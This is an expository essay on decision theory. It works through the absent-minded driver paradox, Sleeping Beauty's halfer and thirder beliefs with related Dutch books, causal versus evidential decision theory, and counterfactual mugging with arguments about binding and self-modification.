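A simpler proposal is that the driver repeats at each exit the calculation he made in the bar. He still knows the payoffs and that the exits look alike, so he can find the policy with the highest value of 4p − 3p² and follow it. He doesn't have to remember his plan or estimate the probability that this is the first exit. In the 1, 0 and 2 example, he can use the calculation to pick the best of the three action-optimal policies. It also works when he cannot randomise, in which case the best policy is to drive on.

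Arbital presents this as the answer of a policy-level theory and calls it strange that the reasonable act could differ from the best policy, or that finding it should need separate reasoning. The driver's two choices are connected because he has the same information and reasons in the same way at both exits. On this view he should take that connection into account in both directions. The driver in the original paradox does so only for later exits, while one who follows Aumann and his co-authors ignores the connection in both directions when choosing and comes back to 2/3.

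The calculation has to count each trip once. If the driver lets his belief vary with p and maximises his expected payoff averaged over visits to exits, the quantity he maximises is (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p). The best p is then about 0.53, because the average counts a trip past both exits twice, although the driver receives its payoff only once.

Economists also find the planning calculation convenient. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) studies a person who responds to offers and faces a version of the driver's problem in which the payoffs depend on the other side's strategy. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the outcomes of its main equilibrium concept are exactly those in which she uses a planning-optimal policy against that strategy. Economists can therefore find these equilibria without working out what she believes about the date each time she receives an offer.

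A causal decision theorist can still object that repeating the calculation answers the wrong question, because turning the wheel at one exit has no effect on what the driver does at the other. He will reason the same way at both, which gives him evidence about his choice at the other exit but no way to cause it. Aumann and his co-authors make a similar complaint about full control of the later exit, which they say depends on a "mysterious psychic process".

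Piccione and Rubinstein use their critics' own phrase against them. They ask what mysterious process lets the driver treat a change of mind at this exit as a one-off event that tells him nothing about what he will do at the next, if he will face identical circumstances there. They find the assumptions behind action-optimality plausible but see no compelling reason to treat them as the only way to understand the problem. When their critics ask for an explicit scenario that displays a paradox, they answer that nobody could produce an explicit example of a barber who shaves all and only those who do not shave themselves.

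Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) trace the difficulty to unclear concepts and note that it extends to games with several players. The facts of a case can sometimes settle which analysis applies. The driver's choice at one exit also governs the next if he can reprogram the car, but not if he can only turn the wheel. The original story leaves open which of these he can do.

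## What the driver should believe and bet at an exit

In most of the calculations so far, the driver counted visits to exits and assigned probability 1/(1 + p) to being at the first exit. Philosophers dispute this way of forming beliefs, mainly in discussions of Sleeping Beauty, another problem about forgetting.

### Sleeping Beauty

Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on both Monday and Tuesday. She knows all this, but when she wakes she remembers no earlier waking and can't tell what day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

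*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) gives the usual arguments about what probability Sleeping Beauty should assign to heads when she wakes. Halfers say 1/2, because she was certain to wake however the coin fell, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. Thirders say 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, only a third of her wakings would follow heads.

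Adam Elga, who set out this version in 2000, argued for 1/3 without relying on repetition. If Beauty learned that it was Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely, since the experimenters could toss the coin on Monday night without changing the experiment. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely. So the three possible wakings (Monday after heads, Monday after tails, Tuesday after tails) must have the same probability.

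The dispute continues. Wolfgang Schwarz, a halfer, thinks the answer depends on whether rationality sets any rules for how beliefs at one time must fit beliefs at another. He finds halfing most plausible if it does, and thinks thirding follows if it doesn't.

Milano and Perea (2023) point out in *Rational updating at the crossroads* that nothing Beauty decides can affect whether she is awake on a given day. In this respect her problem is simpler than that of the driver, whose policy affects what he should believe about where he is.

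### Thirding and halfing on the highway

A thirder at an exit uses the rule 1/(1 + p). A halfer instead divides each trip's prior probability equally among its exits. Trips that end at the first exit have probability 1 − p, all of which goes to the first exit. Trips that pass it have probability p, and half of that goes to each exit. A halfer therefore gives the first exit probability

(1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2.

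If the driver's policy is to drive on with probability 2/3, a thirder gives probability 3/5 to being at the first exit, and a halfer gives it 2/3. They differ more about where the trip will end. The halfer still gives the disastrous area probability 1/3, as he did in the bar. The thirder gives it only 1/5, because on average only 100 of every 500 visits to an exit belong to trips that end there.

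Halfing has an odd consequence, even though it looks like the more cautious rule. Suppose a passenger tells a halfer driver that this is the first exit. Before hearing this, the driver gave probability 1/3 to being at the first exit on a trip that ends there, and 1/3 to being there on a trip that continues. If he updates by ordinary conditioning, he must now expect to turn off with probability 1/2. But he hasn't randomised yet, and he knows that his method of randomising makes him turn off with probability 1/3. The same difficulty arises in Sleeping Beauty, where a halfer who learns that it is Monday and conditions on it must raise her confidence in heads to 2/3.

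A bookie can exploit this. In the bar, he offers the driver a bet that wins 1.10 if the car passes the first exit and loses 2 if it turns off there. The driver thinks passing the exit is twice as likely as turning off, so he values the bet at about 0.07 and accepts. At the first exit, the bookie tells him where he is and offers a second bet that loses 1.20 if he drives on and wins 1.90 if he turns off. The driver now thinks driving on and turning off are equally likely, so he values this bet at 0.35 and accepts. Whichever he does, he loses 0.10 on the two bets combined. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable when offered but together guarantee a loss.

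Some halfers, called double-halfers, avoid it by giving up ordinary conditioning in such cases. A double-halfer who learns that this is the first exit applies the halfing rule afresh. Every trip includes exactly one visit to the first exit, so he returns to the probabilities he had in the bar and expects to turn off with probability 1/3. Halfers who do condition are often called Lewisian, after David Lewis. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, argues that their own principles undermine their position. If Beauty can dream, those principles imply that she should give heads probability 1/2 while dreaming, and less once she wakes and updates on having been woken that day.

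Thirders, like halfers, can't always match their confidence to known chances. Suppose the driver tosses a fair coin at every exit and drives on if it lands tails. A thirder assigns probability 1/2 to tails on the present toss, as he should. But he assigns 2/3 to tails on the toss at the first exit, because two-thirds of all visits belong to trips on which that toss landed tails. A halfer assigns 1/2 to tails at the first exit but only 3/8 to tails on the present toss. *Sleeping Beauty is testing a hypothesis*, a blog post by Schwarz, has the same figures for Beauty.

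### Four combinations of belief and decision theory

What the driver should do depends on his decision theory as well as his belief. For an EDT driver, choosing p at this exit is evidence that he chooses p at the other, because the exits look alike. When he considers a different p, he therefore also revises his belief about where he is. A CDT driver holds both that belief and his choice at the other exit fixed, because his present choice causes neither.

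A CDT driver who is a thirder makes the calculation for action-optimality and settles on 2/3. Now suppose he is a halfer and expects to drive on with probability q at the other exit. Driving on rather than turning off still gains him 4 − 3q if this is the first exit and costs him 3 if it is the second. His expected gain is

(1 − q/2)(4 − 3q) − 3(q/2) = 4 − 6.5q + 1.5q²,

which is zero when q is about 0.74. He drives on more often than planned because halfing makes him more confident that the worse exit to take is the one in front of him.

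An EDT driver who is a halfer gives each trip the probability it had in the bar, so he again maximises 4p − 3p² and chooses p = 2/3. If he is a thirder, he maximises his average payoff over visits to exits, which gives the p of about 0.53 found earlier.

| Decision theory | Belief at an exit | Probability of driving on | Expected payoff in the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Thirding | 0.667 | 1.333 |
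| EDT | Halfing | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| EDT | Thirding | 0.528 | 1.275 |
| CDT | Halfing | 0.743 | 1.316 |

The time-consistent policy of 4/9 is not in the table because it mixes the two theories. It holds the driver's belief fixed, as under CDT, but applies his new p to the next exit, as under EDT.

Schwarz works through these combinations in *Lost memories and useless coins* (2015) and finds that all four lead to different solutions. The EDT halfer and the CDT thirder both have a probability of 2/3 in the table, but for the EDT halfer 2/3 is better than any other policy, while the CDT thirder is merely indifferent there.

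Milano and Perea also summarise Schwarz's treatment of a driver who cannot randomise. Under EDT, he should drive on. Under CDT, the decision is unstable because turning off looks better the more confident he is that he drives on. Schwarz suggests that the driver may end up undecided, at the level of confidence that makes both acts equally good. That level is 2/3 or 4/5, depending on whether one assumes a certain uniformity in his choices.

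The figure 4/5 follows if the driver is certain that he does the same at both exits. Suppose he gives probability x to being someone who drives on, and in that case thinks he is equally likely to be at either exit. If he isn't such a person, he must be at the first exit and would turn off at the second. Driving on is worth x + 4(1 − x), and turning off is worth 4 × x/2. These are equal when x = 4/5.

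### Why the drive seems worth more at an exit

Grove and Halpern noticed a puzzle that arises even if the driver never considers changing his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein discuss it in their follow-up. In the bar, the driver values the best plan at 4/3, so he would consider that a fair price for giving up the trip. At an exit, if he is a thirder, he values the same plan at 8/5 and would refuse 4/3. He knew in the bar that he would reach an exit and value the plan more highly.

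The difference arises because one average is over trips and the other is over visits to exits. On 300 trips with p = 2/3, he earns 400 in all, or 4/3 per trip. If he records a trip's final payoff once for each exit he visits, he counts trips home and to the motel twice, but trips to the disastrous area only once. His entries total 800 over 500 visits, an average of 8/5. Both averages are correct, but he is paid once per trip.

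Grove and Halpern compare two ways of assigning probabilities to pairs of a trip and an exit on it. One divides each trip's probability among its exits, as in halfing, and gives the drive an expected value of 4/3 both in the bar and at an exit. The other gives each visit to an exit the full weight of its trip, as in thirding, and the expected value rises from 4/3 in the bar to 8/5 at an exit.

The difference matters if someone offers the driver 1.5 at every exit to give up the trip. He gets 1.5 per trip if he always accepts, but averages only 1.33 if he always refuses and follows his plan. Yet a thirder who expects to refuse at the other exit calculates an expected payoff of 1.6 from refusing at this one, so he refuses here too.

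The same double counting explains why an EDT driver who is a thirder prefers 0.53 to 2/3. With p = 0.53, he earns only about 383 over 300 trips, but he also makes fewer visits, about 458. His entries total about 765, so his average per visit rises to 1.67 even though his average per trip falls.

Halfing avoids this, and Schwarz (2008) concluded in *The Absentminded Driver* that halfers face no paradox. This is right for a halfer who evaluates whole policies, as an EDT driver does. But a halfer who treats what he does at the other exit as fixed still departs from the plan, as the figure of 0.74 shows. Schwarz also noted in *Absentmindedness and persistent instability* that, on one interpretation of the case, the decision stays unstable even when the driver can randomise.

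### Bets at every waking

One way to choose between halfing and thirding is to compare how people with each belief fare when they bet on it. Piccione and Rubinstein's original paper has an example with the same structure as Sleeping Beauty. A fair coin decides whether the agent visits an information set once or twice. At each visit, someone offers the agent a bet that wins $1.10 if the coin gave one visit and loses $1 if it gave two.

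A halfer gives each result probability 1/2, so she values a single bet at 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.05 and accepts. But after the second result she accepts twice and loses $2, so before the toss, a policy of accepting has an expected value of 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $2 = −$0.45. Piccione and Rubinstein call this "a sort of 'money pump'", though the halfer still wins $1.10 half the time. A thirder gives the winning result probability 1/3, values the bet at −$0.30 and refuses it.

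Hitchcock (2004), in *Beauty and the Bets*, turns the expected loss into a certain one. On Sunday, a bookie offers Beauty a bet that wins 15 on tails and loses 15 on heads. At each waking, he offers a bet that wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. A halfer considers each bet fair. If the coin lands heads, she loses 15 and wins 10. If it lands tails, she wins 15 and loses 10 twice, so she is down 5 either way. The bookie could add 1 to the winnings from each bet to make her eager to accept, and she would still lose overall.

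Hitchcock requires that the bookie know no more than Beauty does. Without this condition, a bookie can guarantee that a thirder loses too. He offers her a bet on heads on Sunday, when she thinks heads and tails equally likely, and a bet on tails on Monday, when she gives tails probability 2/3. She loses 5 for certain, but only because he knows when it is Monday and offers no bet on Tuesday. If she knew his scheme, she could infer the day from his offer and would refuse it. Hitchcock's own Dutch book meets the condition, since the bookie could undergo the same sleep and memory loss as Beauty and still offer the right bets.

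Hitchcock's Dutch book works against a halfer only if she evaluates the bet at each waking on its own. Draper and Pust, building on a remark by Arntzenius, pointed out that an EDT halfer instead assumes that if she accepts now, she accepts at every waking. Accepting would then win her 10 on heads and lose her 20 on tails, so she refuses. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfing on these grounds and rejects CDT as unsuitable for Beauty's problem.

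### Which pairings bet safely

Rachael Briggs proved a general result in 2010. Suppose a bet has net payoff X in some possible world, where X may be negative, and Beauty wakes N times in that world, which has prior probability P. If she accepts every time, that world contributes P × N × X to her expected winnings, as calculated on Sunday. The four kinds of agent give it these weights at a waking (for thirders, up to a constant that doesn't affect the decision):

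| Decision theory | Belief | Weight given to the world |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Halfing | P × X |
| CDT | Thirding | P × N × X |
| EDT | Halfing | P × N × X |
| EDT | Thirding | P × N × N × X |

A thirder counts the wakings when she forms her belief, and an EDT agent counts them when she calculates the payoff. An agent needs to count them exactly once, but CDT halfers never count them and EDT thirders count them twice. CDT thirders and EDT halfers count them once, and they accept a bet only if accepting it at every waking has a positive expected value on Sunday. A set of such bets also has a positive expected value, so it cannot guarantee a loss.

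Betting well is easier than choosing well at an exit. Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* considers games in which the payoffs from each waking are added together. Under CDT, a thirder maximises her prior expected winnings in all these games, while a halfer sometimes fails to. The driver's payoffs don't add up this way, because what he gains by passing the first exit depends on what he does at the second. So a driver who follows CDT can get stuck with a bad policy even though he is a thirder.

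Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss the wider question in *Can de se choice be ex ante reasonable in games of imperfect recall?* A "de se" choice is one the agent makes from its own position inside the problem. In related work with them, Tewolde and colleagues treat EDT with generalised double-halfing, and CDT with generalised thirding, as two equilibrium concepts, and distinguish both from ex ante optimality. An equilibrium ensures only that the agent has no reason to change what it does at any one information set. The driver has one information set and always reaches it, so for him the EDT and halfing version is the same as the calculation in the bar.

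### Rooms that are alike but distinguishable

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking. Conitzer drops this assumption and constructs a Dutch book against EDT in which Beauty wakes in a coloured room on both Monday and Tuesday. One fair coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or has the opposite colour to Monday's. She sees the colour of her room but remembers no earlier waking.

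Suppose she wakes in a white room. It could be Monday with a grey room on Tuesday, Monday with a black room on Tuesday, or Tuesday after a black room on Monday. She wakes in a white room exactly once in each case, so halfers and thirders agree that each possibility has probability 1/3. The bookie offers her one bet on Sunday and another each time she wakes in a white or black room, but none in a grey room.

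| Second coin | Sunday's bet | Bets in white and black rooms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| Opposite | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |

Everyone accepts Sunday's bet, which is worth 1. In a white room, a CDT agent values the second bet at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and refuses. An EDT agent reasons that if she accepts in a white room, she also accepts in a black one, since only the colour differs. She therefore expects to win 9 twice if the second coin comes up "opposite", and values accepting at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4. She accepts in rooms of both colours and loses 2 overall for certain.

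On Conitzer's account, her mistake is to count the bets she would make in black rooms while considering only some of the cases in which she would make them. When she is in a white room, she counts the bet she would win in the black room if both white and black occur. But being in a white room rules out black followed by grey, the only case in which betting in a black room loses. If she had considered the whole policy on Sunday, she would have seen that accepting the bets in both white and black rooms loses her 3 on average.

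An EDT agent could avoid the problem by denying that her choice in a white room tells her anything about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too. He allows that an agent might learn that her brain handles decisions in white and black rooms separately, but one case in which it doesn't is enough for his argument against EDT. The problem also arises without memory loss, for two agents who think alike and share a bank account, one waking in the white rooms and the other in the black.

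The original driver is safe from this Dutch book because his exits look exactly alike and Briggs's assumption holds. He would be vulnerable if the exits had randomly coloured signs that had no bearing on his choice, and he still took what he did at a white sign as evidence of what he did at a black one.

### Milano and Perea's defence of 0.53

Briggs counts EDT with thirding among the unsafe pairings, but Milano and Perea argue that its answer, driving on with probability 0.53, is the only one that protects the driver from a sure loss.

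They reject the assumption that the driver learns nothing on reaching an exit. Their model divides the night into two periods, and the driver may be in either period of a trip to any of the three destinations, which gives six possibilities. They split each trip's probability equally between its two periods. By the second period of a trip to the disastrous area, the driver has left the highway, so seeing an exit rules out that possibility. Ordinary conditioning then gives the first exit a probability of (1/2)/((1 + p)/2) = 1/(1 + p), the thirder's figure.

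If the whole probability of a trip to the disastrous area went to its first period, instead of being divided equally across its periods, seeing an exit would rule out nothing and the driver would be a halfer. Milano and Perea defend the equal division by symmetry and argue that giving it up would expose the driver to a Dutch book.

They then have him choose one p for both exits and let his belief vary with it, which is how he gets p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. They say their solution doesn't depend on EDT. In their view, the driver is the same person with the same powers of reasoning at both exits, so it would be odd to hold his choice at one exit fixed while varying his choice at the other.

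Their theorem concerns two bets on whether the driver will reach home or the motel, which they call a safe harbour. He gets one bet in the bar and the other at every exit he reaches, so he gets the second bet twice on a safe trip and once on a trip to the disastrous area. He gives a safe harbour probability p in the bar and q at an exit. Milano and Perea prove that no such pair of bets can trap him if and only if

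q/(1 − q) = 2p/(1 − p).

In other words, he must double the odds of a safe harbour when he sees an exit, as a thirder does.

But this condition relates his belief at the exit to his policy, and any policy under which he sometimes turns off and sometimes drives on can meet it. If he drives on with probability 2/3, the odds of a safe harbour are two to one in the bar and should be four to one at an exit. A thirder who keeps to the original plan has those odds, so the theorem is no reason for him to prefer 0.53.

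The disagreement with Briggs comes from how the driver evaluates the bets. Milano and Perea have him consider only the bet in front of him, since he has no immediate control over the other. A CDT agent bets this way, and Briggs too finds that a CDT agent should be a thirder. But when the driver chooses how to drive, Milano and Perea have him treat his choice as applying to both exits.

If he treated the bets as he treats the driving, a bookie could trap him. Suppose he drives on with probability 0.53. In the bar he accepts a bet that loses 2.25 if he reaches a safe harbour and wins 2.75 if he does not, which is worth about 0.11. At each exit the bookie offers a bet that wins 1 on a safe trip and loses 3 otherwise. There the driver believes he will reach a safe harbour with probability 0.69. If he assumes that accepting here means accepting at both exits, he values this bet at 0.69 × 2 − 0.31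 × 3, or about 0.45, and takes it. On a safe trip he loses 2.25 on the bar bet and wins 2 at the exits, and on a trip to the disastrous area he wins 2.75 on the bar bet and loses 3 at the exit, so he always loses 0.25.

Milano and Perea's paper also contains a different model, in which the driver is unsure how absent-minded he is. He may be absent-minded at neither exit, one or both, and he doesn't notice an exit when he is absent-minded there. Planning to turn off gets him home only if he misses the first exit and notices the second. It is the better plan if four times the probability of that case, plus the probability of missing both exits, is more than 1. When he notices an exit, he learns that he won't miss both. He would have reached the motel in that case whatever he planned, so ruling it out doesn't change which plan is better. This model removes the conflict between plan and act,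 but it also removes much of the original problem, since this driver never has to make the same choice twice on one trip.

In the original problem, Milano and Perea think the driver should continue with probability 2/3 if he must commit in the bar, and with probability 0.53 if he is free to choose at the exit. They see no inconsistency, because he learns something after leaving the bar. But he can predict in the bar that he will learn it on every trip, and that acting on it will lower his average payoff from 1.33 to 1.28.

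## Counterfactual mugging: paying after the coin has landed

The driver's problem arises because he doesn't know which exit he is at. In counterfactual mugging, the agent knows exactly where it is and has forgotten nothing, but the best plan still seems to require something other than the best act.

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Omega flips a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The agent's two pure policies compare as follows.

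| Policy when asked | Payoff after heads | Payoff after tails | Expected payoff before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

Paying would still be the better policy with a biased coin, as long as the probability of heads was above 1/101. It would also be better with a fair coin and a poor predictor. If Omega predicts correctly with probability r, a payer expects 5,000r − 50 dollars and a refuser expects 5,000(1 − r), so paying is better whenever r is above 0.505. But an agent that knows the coin landed tails would be $100 worse off for paying, regardless of these probabilities and even if the prize had been a billion dollars.

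### What the stipulations rule out

Nesov adds several conditions, each of which removes an easy way out.

Nesov's agent first hears of the game after it has lost the toss, so it had no chance to commit itself to paying. If it had known about the game in advance, it could have signed a contract to pay a third party $1,000 if it refused Omega. After tails, refusing would then cost $1,000 and paying Omega only $100, so the agent would pay Omega under any decision theory.

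Nesov stipulates that Omega will never come back and that the agent's decision will change nothing else in the world. If Omega returned every week, an agent might pay today so that Omega would expect it to pay next time, because an even chance of $10,000 is well worth $100. Since nothing else will change, the agent also can't be paying for gratitude or reputation.

The condition about the coin addresses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. If a quantum event decided the toss, another version of the agent would really receive the $10,000, and the agent might pay for that version's sake. Nesov therefore assumes that the coin lands the same way in nearly every branch, and that the agent doesn't care about the few exceptions. The coin is fair only in the sense that, before the toss, the agent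 would have had no more reason to expect heads than tails.

Finally, Omega is honest, and the agent knows it. One reader made fun of this condition by posting a comment as Omega, announcing that the coin had landed tails and asking everyone for $100. Another reader replied that he had forgotten to give them any reason to believe him. The condition becomes harder to accept as the stakes rise. When someone imagined Omega asking the agent to murder fifteen people, another person replied that the agent should sooner conclude that it had gone insane.

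Another reader tried to make the case realistic. Two lottery tickets are left, at $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Some readers thought you should pay him, but Bob is a friend, and you may want similar favours from him in future. Nesov's conditions exclude both of these reasons for paying. His case also links the prize to your willingness to pay, whereas nothing in Bob's story suggests that he would have kept the winnings from someone who wouldn't have repaid him.

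### The beggar and the god

The idea is older than Nesov's post. A commenter on the post pointed to a 2007 report by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran about Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley. Von Korff imagined a traveller in ancient Greece who meets either a beggar or a god each day. The traveller can give the beggar a penny. The god gives the traveller a gold coin, but only if the traveller would have given a penny had they met a beggar instead.

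Von Korff wanted a rule under which an agent would take one box in Newcomb's problem but still smoke in the smoking lesion case. He proposed planning all one's future decisions to maximise expected payoff as judged now, and then sticking to the plan. A traveller who follows this rule gives the beggar the penny. Easwaran found this odd because the traveller gives up a real penny so that a merely possible counterpart can receive gold. Von Korff answered that if people could get food only in this way, the generous would visibly prosper and generosity would spread.

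That answer depends on the daily meetings, because a generous traveller collects real gold from the gods they meet on other days. Nesov's agent meets Omega only once, after the coin has landed tails, so it gets nothing for paying.

### Why EDT refuses as well

A CDT agent refuses because paying has no good effects. One might expect EDT to favour paying, since it takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

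Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes both theories as a single formula. The expected utility of an act a is

EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) × u(w),

where the sum runs over all possible worlds w, u(w) is the value of a world to the agent, and cr(w : a) is the agent's present probability for that world given the act. For EDT, "given" means conditional on the act. For CDT, it means on the supposition that the agent performs the act, with everything the act doesn't affect held fixed.

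Both theories start from the agent's present probabilities. Once the agent has updated on tails, heads has probability zero. Conditioning on payment can't raise that probability, and payment can't change how the coin landed. Under either theory, then, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0.

Paying Omega is good evidence that the agent would have won $10,000 on heads, just as taking one box in Newcomb's problem is good evidence that the opaque box is full. But this evidence is of no use to an agent that already knows the coin landed tails.

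EDT gives the same kind of verdict in a version of Newcomb's problem due to Gibbard and Harper, which Meacham discusses. Both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees whether the million is there before choosing. An EDT agent takes both boxes whatever it sees, and the predictor foresees this, so the agent usually gets $1,000. Someone who would take only the first box whatever they saw usually gets a million.

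Someone who sticks to the plan in the transparent-boxes problem ends up rich, so sticking to a plan is easier to justify there than in the mugging. *Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes problems where following the earlier plan benefits the actual agent from problems like the mugging, where the gains go to other possible selves. By the time the agent decides, it no longer believes those selves exist.

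The absent-minded driver could update his beliefs and still be content with p = 2/3 if he counted visits and held his choice at the other exit fixed. In the mugging, once heads has probability zero, no way of dividing belief among places can justify paying, unless the agent suspects that it is only a simulation Omega is running to make its prediction. As a policy, always paying is better than randomising. If the agent pays with some probability and Omega gives the prize with the same probability, the expected payoff rises linearly with that probability, from $0 to $4,950.

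Schwarz's blog post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* has useful terms for this conflict. A plan is rationally choosable if it would be a rational choice for someone whose options were whole plans. It is rationally implementable if, at each point, the agent could rationally do what the plan prescribes. Before the toss, paying is the choosable plan, but an agent that updates and then follows CDT or EDT can't rationally implement it. Such an agent can implement only the plan of refusing, which it wouldn't have chosen. Those who argue for paying try to show that something has gone wrong when the choosable plan isn't implementable.

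### Binding oneself before the toss

Almost everyone agrees that an agent who hears about the game early enough should bind itself to pay. The exception, as in Newcomb's problem, is a CDT agent that binds itself too late to influence the prediction, since it would expect only an even chance of losing $100. If Omega makes its prediction after the agent has had time to bind itself, CDT and EDT agents would both bind themselves.

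One argument for paying is that the agent should do now what it would have bound itself to do. Those who would refuse can draw on *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003), which defends people who fare badly because they can't bind themselves.

In their main example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, so that he finishes in a fixed time. Eve may eat whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces she must leave the Garden. Whatever she does with the other pieces, taking the one on offer gives her more apple, and one piece can't make a finite number infinite. If she is sure that her choice now won't influence her later choices, she takes every piece and loses the Garden. Meacham gives the whole apple a value of 1 to her and expulsion a value of −10, so she ends up 9 worse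 off than if she had taken nothing.

Arntzenius and colleagues think Eve has made no mistake. If she could irrevocably bind herself to stop after a million pieces, she should. But just intending to stop there is useless, because the next piece will be as tempting as the last. They deny that a series of choices can be irrational when each choice in it is rational, since people only ever face one decision at a time. Eve suffers because she can't bind herself, and they don't consider this inability irrational. Someone who refuses to pay Omega can likewise say that they would have bound themselves to pay if they'd had the chance.

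Schwarz argues that a reason to bind yourself to an act need not be a reason to perform it. If you bind yourself to take one box in Newcomb's problem, you in effect turn your later self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything. In the same way, it can be wise to arrange for an automaton that would pay Omega, but an agent who is still free to decide has no reason to imitate it.

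Meacham rejects the more general defence. He first distinguishes two meanings of binding. It might be an extra option, an act available now that leads directly to the outcome of a whole plan. Or it might be willpower, an agent's ability to always carry out its plans. Arntzenius and colleagues need the first meaning, because willpower doesn't help an agent that follows CDT or EDT at every step. Such an agent would stop following its theory if it carried out a plan to depart from it.

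Meacham argues that if binding is an extra option, an agent that has it faces a different problem from one that doesn't. The fact that Eve would be all right if she could bind herself shows only that she would be all right in a different situation. He compares her case to that of a man who believes that Death has predicted which of two cities he will visit and is waiting for him there. The man would have an even chance of surviving if he had a coin whose fall Death couldn't predict, but that doesn't excuse a theory that gives bad advice to a man without a coin.

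Meacham accepts that a theory shouldn't be blamed for a bad result that no theory could avoid without binding. In Eve's case, some rules do avoid the bad result, including one of his own. Some rules also avoid it in the mugging, if the bad result is having a policy worth $0 when another was worth $4,950. If the bad result is instead losing $100 after tails, the payer has to explain the loss.

### What sort of agent to be

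A reader of Nesov's post argued for paying without mentioning contracts. Suppose Omega had instead told the agent that the coin had landed heads, but that the agent would get nothing because it would have refused to pay on tails. The agent would then wish it were the sort of person who pays. The reader concluded that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who does X given Y had "better bloody well do X" when Y happens.

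Another reader objected that this was not the situation in question, because the coin had already landed. A third asked how much the argument depended on human psychology. People form habits, so paying once might make them more likely to pay again, but Nesov's agent will never see Omega again. Without habits, the argument is nearly a matter of definition, since someone who refuses when asked was never a person who pays when asked. It shows that nobody can have both the $100 and the disposition that would have won the $10,000, but not which of them to give up after tails.

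The usual reply is that a good disposition can require a bad act. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz calls it standard lore among decision theorists that it is sometimes better to be irrational, and gives blackmail as one example. A person known to refuse every blackmailer, whatever the consequences, may never be blackmailed. If someone blackmails them anyway, refusing can still be ruinous. On this view, it was good before the toss to be disposed to pay, but paying after the coin lands tails is a bad act which that disposition requires.

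Self-modification makes the argument more precise. Meacham, following Brian Skyrms, calls a decision rule self-recommending if an agent using it to choose among all possible ways of deciding would rank it among the best. He applies the test only to agents who expect to update in the ordinary way, keep the same values and almost certainly go on following the rule. EDT fails the test in counterfactual mugging. Before the toss, an EDT agent expects $4,950 from being an agent that pays and $0 from staying as it is, so it would make itself an agent that pays if it could.

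But how much the agent would rewrite depends on when it does so. Suppose Omega tells an EDT agent at eleven o'clock that the coin has landed tails, and the agent gains the power to rewrite itself at noon. It will make itself pay in any mugging whose result it hasn't yet heard, but not in the eleven o'clock one, where paying can only cost it $100. A CDT agent would also leave out any mugging for which Omega had already made its prediction. Nesov's agent has heard the result, so the power to rewrite itself on the spot wouldn't lead it to pay. Self-modification supports paying here only if we add the binding argument, that the agent should act as it would have rewritten itself to act earlier.

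### Which people to average over

If Omega plays the game with 200 payers and the coin lands heads for half of them, they make a net $990,000 in total, while 200 refusers make nothing. Evidential decision theorists have long used a similar comparison against causal decision theorists in Newcomb's problem, where it is known as "why ain'cha rich?"

In the mugging, the comparison also counts against EDT. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues that the wealth of evidential decision theorists in Newcomb problems doesn't vindicate their theory, because their success doesn't generalise. Meacham describes a case by Arntzenius in which they do worse than causal decision theorists. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games. A bet on them wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor announces whether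 the bettor will win it. An EDT bettor who is told they will win prefers winning $2 to winning $1, and one who is told they will lose prefers losing $1 to losing $2, so they always bet on the Red Sox and can expect to lose $7 over the ten games. A CDT bettor ignores the announcement, bets on the Yankees and can expect to win $7.

The baseball bettor who updates loses real money. In counterfactual mugging, however, the people who pay after tails lose $100 each, while those who refuse lose nothing. The payers are ahead on average only if the average includes the people whose coin landed heads, and the dispute is about whether the agent should still care about those outcomes. The argument from averages therefore looks circular to someone who would refuse.

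Defenders of paying answer that people study such problems to guide future choices. Someone thinking about the mugging today doesn't know how the coin will land, so they should average over both results. This is a good reason to decide today to pay, but the argument is weaker for someone who meets Omega without having thought about the problem before.

### Acting on one's initial probabilities

Meacham's own rule reaches such a person, because it doesn't require any earlier decision. He calls it cohesive decision theory. A comprehensive strategy S assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face, and its value is

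CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w),

where ic and iu are the agent's initial probabilities and values. The agent does whatever the best strategy prescribes for its present problem. If the initial probabilities of heads and tails are equal, strategies that pay Omega beat otherwise identical ones that refuse, so the agent pays.

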